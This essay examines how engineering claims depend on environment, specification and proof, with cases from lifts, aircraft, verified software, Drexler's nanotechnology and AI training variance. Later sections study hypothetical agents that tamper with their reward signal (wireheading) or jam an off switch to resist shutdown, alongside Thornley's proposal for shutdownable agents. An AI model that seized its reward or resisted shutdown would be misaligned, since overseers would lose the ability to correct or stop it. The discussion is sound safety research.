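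One reason prediction was so hard may be that a small error about the outer environment can cause a large error about a system's behaviour, even when the designer knows exactly how its processor works. In a standard simple model of a shared processor, jobs arrive at random and each needs one second of the processor's time on average. If the processor is busy for a fraction u of the time, the average job takes 1/(1 − u) seconds to finish. A designer who expects the processor to be busy 80% of the time will promise an average of 5 seconds. If users send in 19% more work than that, the processor is busy 95% of the time and the average is 20 seconds. Real users also change what they ask for when the machine is slow, so a designer can't simply measure demand on an old system and assume it will be the same on the new one.

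Simon gives no figures for the inaccurate predictions. He allows that better theory might have made the experiments unnecessary, but says that nobody he knew who was familiar with these systems had a specific idea of how. He says much the same about programs that play games or prove theorems, whose designers knew too little about the range of problems the programs would face. In these cases a complete specification of the machine was not enough, because the property people cared about, such as a quick response, depended just as much on something outside the machine.

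### Writing the assumptions down

Software engineers have a compact way of stating this dependence:

K, S ⊢ R

K stands for knowledge about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. As in Staples's formula, ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E instead of K. He insists that a requirement concerns the world and not the machine. For him, a specification describes what a computer must do at its boundary with the world, in enough detail for a programmer to build it without knowing anything else about the environment. Pamela Zave, who developed the approach with him, writes that for requirements the environment "is the only thing".

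Jackson's example is a lift. Passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the computer can only switch a motor on and off and read sensors. The designer therefore relies on facts about the equipment. The sensor for each floor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off. The specification is to turn the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on. It follows that the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough.

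Now suppose a worn brake lets the car travel 10 inches. It will stop 1.75 inches above the floor and somebody may trip, even though the program does exactly what its specification requires. The programmer can't find the fault by checking the program against S, because the fault is in K.

Jackson adds that K has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is operating. New systems change people's habits, and he mentions traffic patterns as notoriously hard to predict. An accurate survey of the roads before a city installs new traffic lights might still give the wrong K. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula needed a similar correction when gripping wore down the gripper's pads.

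People can also be wrong about what a signal means. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a light on the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The light showed whether there was current in the electromagnet that moved the valve. The light's designers had in effect assumed that the valve always moved when the current was switched on or off.

The main example in van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* is a car whose computer releases the handbrake for the driver. When the driver presses the accelerator, the engine speeds up, and the computer takes this as a sign that the driver wants to move off. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning comes on, so on a hot day the brake could release while the car is still parked. Van Lamsweerde suggests supposing that each assumption in turn is false and looking for anything that could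 make it so. This is a good discipline, but someone still has to think of the air conditioning, which appears unrelated to the handbrake.

A similar mismatch contributed to a fatal accident at Warsaw on September 14, 1993. An Airbus A320 landed in a thunderstorm, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank, and two people died (Ladkin, 1995, *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*). Reversing the engines' thrust in the air would be catastrophic, so the aircraft's computer prevented it until the sensors indicated a landing. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the crew had been warned about the wind and followed the flight manual by approaching faster than usual. The plane touched down so lightly that the left landing gear did not compress enough to register. The spoilers (panels that reduce lift) and thrust reversers came on about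 9 seconds late. Van Lamsweerde suggests that the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving along the runway may also have failed, since they may not turn on a film of water. O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements* reports that the inquiry found the braking software had worked as specified.

### What a proof about a program covers

Software is also an unusually clear test of how much the environment premise matters, because engineers can support the derivation premise with a mathematical proof. In formal verification, they state in logic what a program should do and prove that it does this for every possible input, usually with another program checking each step. Testing can't match this coverage. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of 32-bit numbers, so testing an addition routine on all of them would take almost 600 years at a billion pairs a second.

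According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Philosophy of Engineering* (2010), the computer scientist Tony Hoare held that engineers can in principle prove that a design conforms to its specification. Edsger Dijkstra wanted to put a formal specification between a program and the world, so that programmers could reason about the program alone. *Engineering and Software Engineering* objects that the program and the world are inseparable. The developers of a radiotherapy system, for instance, have to consider whether staff might confuse one patient with another.

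The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988). Given rules for what each instruction does, mathematicians can prove theorems about a program's text, which is an abstract object. But a running program is a physical process, and nobody can establish by proof alone that the computer's circuits follow those rules. A proof therefore supports only the conditional claim that the output will be correct if the machine behaves as the rules describe.

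Some computer scientists replied that they had never claimed to prove anything about physical objects. Engineers can also verify a chip's design, but Fetzer's point would then apply to the physical chip. He seems to be right about the logic, but his point applies equally to any calculation about a steel beam, and engineers rely on those every day. Computers are very good nomological machines, since their designers use clocks and fixed voltage ranges to shield the 0s and 1s from most physical differences. Fetzer's argument shows that a gap exists between a proof and a machine, but someone has to look for faults in verified software to find out how often something goes wrong there.

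### Testing a verified compiler

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions for a particular processor. An error in the compiler can make a correct program give wrong answers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The C standard leaves the meaning of some programs open, so Csmith avoids 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and doesn't depend on any of 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, which ensures that each program has only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault.

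Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of these compilers was CompCert, much of which its developers had proved correct.

Six of CompCert's mistranslations came from the part that first reads the program, the front end, which the proof did not cover. In one case the program tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a number that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false. Two more bugs came from a gap in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. One kind of PowerPC instruction has room for a 16-bit number, which can't be lower than −32,768, and CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. Its developers had left out the limit because they assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would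 reject such a number. The assembler did reject it, so their assumption about CompCert's environment was correct in this case.

The proof was effective where it applied. The researchers found bugs in the middle stages of every compiler they tested except CompCert. These stages rearrange a program to make it faster. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly because of their reports. In early 2011, the researchers used about six years of processor time testing the version then in development and found no mistranslations. Csmith did not generate programs with text strings, recursion or decimal fractions, so the result doesn't cover those features. Even so, Csmith had found mistranslations in each commercial compiler within a few hours.

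### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, often so that the service keeps running if one crashes. The computers keep their copies of the data consistent by following a set of rules called a protocol, which is very hard to implement correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, simulated network and disk faults, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others.

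They found 16 bugs. Most were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example | Premise that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network would return a whole request, and crashed when it got part of one | Environment |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once | Measure |
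| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving program crashed, another tool reported that the software had passed | Derivation |

The shim layer is part of the finished system, so a customer would consider its bugs to be bugs in the product. But the proof treated the shim as part of the verified code's environment and depended on assumptions about it. Chapar's protocol, for example, assumed a reliable network, while its shim sent messages by a method that can lose them or deliver them twice. When a server received an old update a second time, it applied the update again and overwrote newer data. A user could then see the reply to a message but not the message itself. Nine of the 11 shim bugs could make servers crash or hang, a serious fault in a system meant to survive crashes.

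The specification bugs show how a correct proof can establish too little. IronFleet had code to ignore repeated requests. The researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that, as they understood it, the property they had set out to prove did not include ignoring repeats. A customer who understood the property differently would have expected a guarantee the proof did not cover.

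Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, but found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. They explain the difference by arguing that an error in verified code can survive only if the specification or the tools contain a matching error. Still, the 12 protocol bugs were only about 2% of the 555 reports sampled. About 70% of the reports concerned data storage and management tools, and a proof about the protocol would not have prevented those bugs.

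The study doesn't show how often Fetzer's gap between program and hardware causes trouble, because the researchers did not look for hardware faults. They found wrong assumptions about neighbouring software, usually within a few hundred lines of code at the boundary of the proof, which makes the assumptions easier to test. The researchers built tests that ran the shim layer without the verified code and checked whether messages and records came through intact when the network or disk misbehaved. Together with checks on the specifications and tools, these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. But the researchers wrote the tests after finding the bugs, so the figure doesn't show how many unknown bugs the tests would catch.

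One bug that the tests miss was in code that a tool generated from the verified program. When a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the server helping it ran out of a type of working memory and crashed. The proof did not account for the size of that memory, so reading the proof would not have led a tester to check it.

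## Claims about machines that nobody has built

Researchers could run the verified programs from the previous section and look for bugs. But people sometimes make claims about a design when there is no prototype and nobody has the tools to make one. Such designs are radical in Vincenti's sense, and the evidence for claims about them has to come from calculation and from experience with other things.

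### Exploratory engineering

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, calls this kind of work exploratory engineering. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he compares it with conceptual design, the first phase of an ordinary engineering project. The methods are similar, but the exploratory engineer wants to know what future factories could make and doesn't expect to build anything soon.

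Drexler set out rules for analyzing unbuilt machines in an appendix to *Nanosystems*, his 1992 book about machines made of molecules. Phoenix quotes some of them in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. Drexler rejects any device that would break a physical law or need a material stronger than those that scientists know or that accepted models describe. He aims only for a lower bound on performance, so a future machine may do better but should not do worse. *Theoretical Applied Science* adds that the designs should be simple, with conservative margins, and should use only mature science. That excludes wormholes, because the theory is too new, and good long-range weather forecasts, because they would require a scientific advance and not just better engineering.

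An ordinary design claim is that everything built to a particular specification will have property P, while an exploratory claim is that this is true of at least one specification within known physics. An engineer making an exploratory claim can therefore pick whichever design is easiest to analyse, even if another would be cheaper or faster.

For example, Drexler argued in a 1981 paper, reprinted in *Engines of Creation*, that engineers could design new proteins even though chemists could not yet predict how natural proteins would fold from their amino acid sequences. Natural proteins evolved to fold, but not in ways that chemists find easy to predict, and engineers don't need to understand every protein. There are about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible chains of 1,000 amino acids, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, engineers would still have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

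That number doesn't show that anyone could find one, since a random search would never succeed. So Drexler also listed features, such as well-placed electric charges and chemical cross-links, that should hold a chain in a chosen shape. He was right about this step, and the biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins.

### Calculating a rocket in advance

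Drexler's favourite precedent is spaceflight. Early in the twentieth century nobody could build a large rocket, but engineers understood the physics of propulsion and could estimate the weight and strength of aluminium structures reasonably well. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, had published the main equation in 1903:

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

Δv is the speed a rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass before and after it burns its fuel. Suppose reaching orbit takes 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance, and the exhaust leaves at 3 km/s. Then m₀/m₁ has to be about 23. A single-stage rocket would have only 4.4% of its starting mass left for tanks, engines and cargo, so if the tanks and engines make up 10% of that starting mass, it can't reach orbit.

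A rocket can instead split the job equally between two stages and drop the first when it is empty. Each stage ends its burn with about 21% of the mass it started with. Its own tanks and engines make up 10% of that starting mass, which leaves 11% for whatever it carries. The cargo is then about 1.2% of the launch mass, or 1.2 tonnes for a 100-tonne rocket. If the tanks and engines turn out to be 50% heavier than expected, the rocket still puts about 0.35 tonnes into orbit.

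The claim that some two-stage rocket can reach orbit would still hold with a 50% error in the weight of the structure, although the same error would cut the cargo by more than two thirds. Exploratory engineering works best for claims like this one, where the designer needs only one working design and can include a margin for error.

The calculation doesn't show when anyone will build the machine. Sputnik reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky published. In *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepts most of Drexler's physics but objects that it gives little indication of how fast anyone will develop the technology. He guessed that full nanotechnology would take one to three more centuries.

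Spaceflight is also an example that people picked after it had succeeded. The same is true of other popular examples, such as Alan Turing's work on computers in the 1930s and Richard Feynman's 1959 argument that physics would allow someone to write an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin. To judge how reliable the method is, we would also need to count the careful calculations about machines that never worked.

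### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

Drexler applied the method to factories that would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. He argued in *Nanosystems* that such a factory could assemble a kilogram of product in under three hours. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he calculates that a conveyor moving at 10 cm per second, with parts one nanometre apart, would carry 100 million parts past a given point each second, so one device could perform about 100 million reactions per second. The arithmetic is correct and the speed is modest, but the result also depends on whether each molecule reacts in the right place, which the arithmetic doesn't cover.

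Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, thought that the molecules would not do so. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) summarises his two objections. The "sticky fingers" objection is that atoms would stick to the tool that was supposed to release them. The "fat fingers" objection is that controlling a reaction takes about ten atoms' worth of tools, which would not fit into the space. Drexler replied that experimenters had already placed single atoms, and that a reaction needs a tool with only about three atoms at its tip. He also complained that Smalley was attacking a "universal assembler" that could make anything, which he had never proposed in that strong sense.

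The physicist Richard Jones made a different objection in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. He says *Nanosystems* is a careful book with no obvious errors, and its proposals don't obviously break physical laws, but many vital components are still "black boxes", with a stated function but no worked-out design. He also thinks Drexler's supporters underestimate the strong forces between surfaces at this scale and Brownian motion, the constant jostling of molecules.

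Drexler and Jones both take the molecular machines in living cells as proof that some such technology is possible, but they disagree about how much else cells prove. In *NanoDebate* (2005), Jones points out that biological machines are floppy and work in an environment dominated by Brownian motion. Drexler wants stiff parts like those in ordinary machinery, so cells are a weak precedent for his version.

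The US National Academies reviewed the question in 2006 at the request of Congress. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the reviewers found no specific flaws in Drexler's calculations. They still did not consider the calculations a reliable basis for prediction, because the range of possible reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". They recommended funding experiments. The Royal Society was more dismissive and said in a report that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, but it devoted only a couple of pages to the matter.

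Chris Phoenix, a supporter of Drexler's, thinks that critics should have to do more than this. In his view, scientists should check the work for specific errors, and if they find none, they should say "I don't know" and let engineers try. That is a fair rule for anyone who claims that the machines are impossible. But the National Academies made a weaker claim, that nobody could yet tell how well the machines would work. A critic can support that claim by pointing to an important quantity that nobody has measured.

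The error rate can be too uncertain for an ordinary safety margin to cover. Suppose a part takes 10,000 steps to assemble and a single mistake ruins it. If one step in a million goes wrong, 99% of the parts will be good, but if one step in a thousand goes wrong, fewer than one part in 20,000 will be. A rocket designer could allow for tanks 50% heavier than expected, but a 50% margin is no help when the estimated error rate could be off by a factor of a thousand.

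Drexler also proposed an answer to this, which was to have a machine check each step and redo the bad ones. The final error rate is then roughly the raw error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the check misses. If one step in a thousand goes wrong and the check misses one error in a thousand, the final rate is one in a million. Some cells copy DNA with about one error per 10¹¹ units. This is a good argument that low error rates are physically possible, but nobody has built the checking device for Drexler's factory either.

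The main disagreement is over whether the calculations use mature science. In one sense they do, because quantum mechanics covers all of chemistry. But nobody can solve its equations exactly for a large group of atoms, so chemists use approximations and judge their accuracy from experiments on similar reactions. Drexler had much less experimental evidence for the reactions he needed than early rocket engineers had for burning fuel and bending aluminium.

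Experiments since then have not settled the matter. Rintamaki reports that in 2003 a Japanese group used a microscope tip to pick up single silicon atoms and put them down again, which counts against the strongest form of the sticky-fingers objection. A theoretical study in 2008 proposed a set of tools for building diamond-like structures, but Rintamaki found no published experiments that directly followed it up. The lack of progress could mean that the idea is bad or that few people have tried. Even if some specification would work, as Drexler claims, the conformity premise remains a problem, because nobody knows how to make a thing that meets the specification. Drexler himself says that hard molecular machines are simple to design but cannot yet be fabricated.

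### A theorem about agents that maximise reward

Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, propose using exploratory engineering to find out how future AI systems might go wrong. They note that testing and formal verification apply only to particular systems that exist. They want to predict the behaviour of broad classes of future systems from their mathematical structure, and they acknowledge that this stretches Drexler's original definition of the method.

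Their main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable way the universe might be, gives more weight to simpler ones, updates those weights as it makes observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run the original version, but some variants need only finite computation. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of agent like this would take direct control of their own inputs. Researchers call this wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains, and even stopped eating.

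A simplified version of the argument makes its assumptions easier to see. Suppose a warehouse robot receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and always chooses the plan with the highest expected total over the next 1,000 steps. Stacking boxes earns an average of 0.8 per step, or 800 in all. The robot could instead spend 50 steps earning nothing while it tampers with the wire that carries the reward. The tampering has a 90% chance of giving it a reward of 1 at each of the remaining 950 steps, and otherwise it gets nothing. The expected total is 0.9 × 950, or 855, so the robot tampers with the wire.

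The conclusion follows if the robot chooses by expected future reward, knows that tampering is possible, and would get a higher expected reward from tampering than from the work. With an 80% chance of success, tampering would have an expected reward of only 760, and the robot would go on stacking boxes.

The designer can also change what the robot maximises. In 2012 Hibbard showed that an agent with some advance knowledge of its environment can avoid wireheading if, instead of a reward signal, it maximises a utility function defined over its internal model of that environment. A robot that values the boxes its model shows on the shelves gains nothing by tampering with the wire, because it can predict that tampering will put no boxes there.

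### Systems that only approximate the agent

Muehlhauser and Hibbard say that these results don't depend on infinite computation. This answers the objection that AIXI can't be run, but an agent that needs only finite computation may still maximise its reward exactly, which practical systems don't do. An approximation of AIXI has played Pac-Man and other simple games, though Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that some experts doubt this approach will lead to human-level AI.

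In the warehouse example, the values of the two plans differ by 55. A robot that approximates each value with an error of less than 27.5 will still rank the plans correctly and tamper with the wire, so the conclusion also covers robots that are slightly wrong. But a robot that estimates perfectly and looks only 200 steps ahead will keep working, because stacking is then worth 160 and tampering is worth 0.9 × 150, or 135. The plans break even at 450 steps, and a robot with a shorter horizon never tampers, however accurate its estimates are.

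To apply the theorem to a real system, someone has to show that the system's errors are small enough and its horizon long enough. That is hard for a neural network that hasn't been trained yet, partly because two runs of the same recipe can produce different networks. A more basic problem is that the finished network doesn't necessarily choose its actions by predicting reward, even though training used reward to adjust its weights. It may just do the kinds of things that earned reward in training. If no version of the network tampered with its reward during the run, training never directly strengthened that behaviour.

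The theorem is still useful as a warning. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare it to Butler Lampson's 1973 work on the "confinement problem", which used theoretical models to identify a security risk that later researchers worked on. A developer who knows that an ideal agent would seize its inputs has a reason to check whether real agents do the same. Such a theorem is less useful as reassurance. Even if an ideal agent would never seize its inputs, an imperfect copy might, because of one of its imperfections.

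### Agents that don't resist shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has worked out a fuller proposal of this kind for agents that are useful but don't resist being switched off. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes that the agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens from the agent's start until its shutdown.

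Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds £1 to the salary. Someone who has no preference between a career in law and one in music may still have none after the law firm offers another £1. Thornley wants the agent to lack a preference in this second way between an early shutdown and a late one, so that a small improvement to either doesn't make the agent prefer it.

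Preferences between trajectories don't determine what to do when a trajectory's length is uncertain, so Thornley adds conditions on choice under uncertainty. He proves that an agent that meets all of them will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

Suppose that an agent running a shop will earn £10 if people shut it down early and £100 if they shut it down late, with equal probability. For £1 it could jam the off switch and reduce the chance of early shutdown to 5%. An ordinary profit-maximiser would jam the switch, because it would expect to earn £55 if it left the switch alone and 0.05 × £9 + 0.95 × £99, or £94.50, if it jammed it. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for early and late shutdown. Jamming the switch would make it £1 poorer in either case, so it leaves the switch alone.

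The result depends on jamming the switch having a cost. If doing so also brought in £2 of business, the agent would be £1 better off at either length and would jam it. Thornley argues that an agent will generally lose something by resisting shutdown. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about the environment that the proof can't establish.

Developers would also have to produce an agent with these preferences. Thornley and four colleagues tried this with simple agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). The agents collected coins on small grids and could press a button to delay shutdown and lengthen the episode. The researchers reduced the reward whenever an agent had recently chosen the same episode length too often. The agents learned to collect coins effectively at each length and to choose between lengths roughly at random.

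The experiment shows that training can produce the intended behaviour in a simple setting. But an agent might vary its choices because it has no preference about length, or because it has learned that variety earns more reward on these grids. Both agents would behave the same way on the grids, but only the one with no preference would be likely to leave a new kind of off switch alone. So although the theorem gives developers a definite target to train for, they still need separate evidence that a particular network has reached it.

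### A negative claim about missile defence

An argument about an unbuilt system can also show that nobody should rely on it. In 1985 David Parnas, a leading software engineer, resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. He argued in a series of short essays that the software could never be trustworthy.

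Parnas pointed out that the designers would not know what the missiles and decoys would look like, because the enemy would choose them and could change them. The designers also could not test the whole system under realistic conditions before a war. Programmers normally fix large programs after seeing them fail in use, but a nuclear attack would be over before anyone could fix the defence software. Software also has a huge number of possible states and often lacks the smooth behaviour that lets an engineer test a beam at a few loads and interpolate.

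Parnas claimed only that nobody would have good grounds for confidence in the program, not that it would fail. He didn't need to predict how it would behave. He could also make the argument without a specification, as long as any version of the system would face an unknown enemy and have no full rehearsal. In terms of the four premises, he argued that nobody could adequately support the environment premise or find the errors in the derivation.

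The panel he had left disagreed. It concluded in its report that December that the software was feasible if the designers chose a more suitable architecture, with many loosely connected parts that could work on their own. Like Drexler's approach, this means choosing a design partly because engineers can analyse and test it. Such an architecture would help with errors that stay inside one part, but an unexpected decoy could fool all the parts at once. The government never built the full system, so nobody found out how the software would have performed.

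### The HAWK signature scheme

Cryptographers also design for an opponent they can't control, and a case from 2026 shows how a careful argument can fail. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets people check that a message is authentic. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team designed HAWK to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

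HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly, an attacker sees a disguised version of a known lattice and has to work out how to line up the two. The designers assumed that this would take an impractical amount of computing. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could do it faster with a certain kind of symmetry of the lattice. A symmetry maps the lattice onto itself, as a quarter turn does with a square grid. The researchers had not determined whether an attacker could find a usable symmetry in HAWK's lattice.

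Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a cryptographic weakness in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert on lattices. Several copies of the model worked on the problem. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another made it work.

For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the new attack should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. If each operation took equally long, the older attack would have taken around 28,000 years on the same machine. *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse* reports that the designers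 withdrew HAWK from the competition.

The attack would have worked even on a perfect implementation of HAWK. The flaw was in the derivation premise, in an assumption about how hard a problem was, so checking the rest of the argument more carefully would not have exposed it. The attack also shows the weakness of relying on a lack of known errors, as Phoenix's rule encourages people to do. Before the attack, HAWK's supporters could truthfully have said that two years of review had found nothing this serious. The value of such a record depends on who has been looking for errors, and AI has made the search much easier.

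A wider margin could have protected HAWK's users, because the attack is still impractical against larger keys. Doubling the key size would restore the original level of security. But as Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out, HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and bigger keys would remove most of it. Rocket engineers, by contrast, could accept a smaller cargo than they had hoped for and still reach orbit.

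The same article explains why this kind of cryptography is so vulnerable. In a public-key scheme, the calculation has to be easy in one direction and hard in the other, with a shortcut for whoever holds the private key. Cryptographers know only a few mathematical structures that allow this, and nobody has proved that the problems behind them are hard. Ciphers such as AES, in which both parties share a key, can be designed to avoid neat mathematical structure, which makes them harder to break. The full version of AES has had no practical break since it became a standard in 2001.

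Drexler's advice to choose designs that are easy to analyse therefore has a drawback when there is an opponent, because the structure that helps the designer can also help the attacker. A cryptographer also has a harder claim to defend than a rocket designer, who needs one plan that works. The cryptographer has to rule out every practical attack, including those nobody has thought of. A claim that an AI model will never help anyone make a weapon is more like the cryptographer's, since one prompt that got such help would refute it.

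Assumptions about lattices are still being tested. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reported in December that Claude had found a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices, which underlie the adopted standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack is far from practical, and both standards remain secure against it.

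## What a training recipe leaves undetermined

AI developers choose much less of the finished object than a rocket designer, who chooses the thickness of every tank wall, or a cryptographer, who chooses every step of a signature scheme. Developers write a training recipe, and the training run sets the weights. Thompson likewise chose the chip and the scoring rule for his evolved circuit but left the wiring to a search.

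The difference matters most for the derivation premise, that anything built to the specification will behave in the stated way. An engineer can reason from a bridge's parts to its behaviour because somebody put each part there to do a job, whereas nobody assigns jobs to individual weights. An inspector can confirm that a developer used the planned data, objective and optimizer, but this only establishes how the weights were produced, and someone still has to find out what they do.

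### The recipe as a probability distribution

Two runs of one recipe usually end with different weights, so a recipe corresponds to a probability distribution over sets of weights. Write R for the recipe and W for the weights at the end of a run. The chance that a run produces property P is

p = Σ Pr(W = w | R), summed over every set of weights w that has P

A design claim about an untrained network takes the form "a run of recipe R yields a network with property P with probability p". In ordinary design claims, p is very close to 1. The same is true of some claims about networks, such as those that follow from the architecture whatever the weights are.

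A developer could add the seed to the recipe to remove some of the randomness. That might make the result repeatable, but not predictable. Someone who shuffles cards with a seeded computer program can repeat the shuffle exactly, but still has to run the program to learn the order of the cards.

Even with a fixed random seed, training often isn't repeatable in practice. The chips that train networks add many numbers at once, in an order that can vary, and rounding makes the total depend on that order. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Over a long training run, tiny differences like this can grow and produce different networks.

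Estimating p from results alone takes many runs. If n independent runs all have the property, the lowest value of p consistent with the results at 95% confidence satisfies pⁿ = 0.05. After ten successes, p could still be as low as 74%, and ruling out values below 95% takes 59 successes. After one success, p could be as low as 5%. A company that trains its largest model only once therefore learns very little about p from that model turning out well, unless it knows something about why it did.

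### New runs and exact copies

Claims about copies of a finished network are much easier to support, because a computer can check that every digit in a copy of the weights matches the original. No factory can make shafts that precisely, so shafts made from the same drawing differ slightly. With networks, the differences arise between training runs rather than between copies.

A test of one copy therefore applies to every copy with the same surrounding software, instructions and settings. One copy can still give different answers to the same question, because most chatbots generate text partly at random. The environment and measure premises are as hard to establish as before, but there is no need to check whether the copy in use resembles the one in the laboratory.

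Exact copies of a model also share its defects. If each of 1,000 separately made machines has a 1% chance of a defect, about ten will have it. If a training run has a 1% chance of producing the defect and the developer makes 1,000 copies of the resulting model, probably none will have it, but there is a 1% chance that all will.

Developers can combine both kinds of evidence once a model exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. One supporting claim, based on how the company trained these models, is that the training was only "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such a problem. Another, based on an assessment of the finished models, is that the problem is "unlikely" to be there. A model that the company hasn't trained yet can't be assessed this way, so the argument has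 to rest on the training plan and on experience with earlier models.

### A hundred runs with nearly the same score

Researchers can run a training recipe repeatedly to measure how much it leaves open. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT, an early language model, and trained each further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

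On new sentences of the kind used in training, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. The researchers then tested the runs on sentences that expose a shortcut. A network can do well in training by assuming that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

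The runs still performed fairly consistently on five of the second test's six main categories. So the recipe determined a lot about these networks, including some of their mistakes, but not whether they would use grammar or count shared words. McCoy and his colleagues think the runs differed on this because many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found the two groups of networks in separate valleys of the training error, so they seem to be distinct solutions rather than better and worse versions of one.

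D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the problem its usual name, calling a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do about equally well on held-out data. Held-out data resembles the training data, but developers set it aside for testing. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

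The paper distinguishes underspecification from a flaw in the data that affects every run. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and one classifier learned to treat the ink as a sign of cancer. Because the ink does help predict the diagnosis in such photographs, retraining the classifier on them should produce the same fault, and a test of one run would be a good guide to the next. When a procedure is underspecified, one run can pass a test that the next one fails. D'Amour and colleagues found signs of this in a system that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. The performance of ten versions varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

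Some of the variation in studies like these comes from the tests, because a network can do well on a particular set of questions by luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 runs each of a smaller and a larger version of BERT. The smaller one's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited supply of questions. For the larger one the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation reflected real differences between the trained networks. Luck with the questions can easily explain a difference of half a point between two runs, but not plausibly a range from 0% to 66%.

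### Repeated runs of newer models

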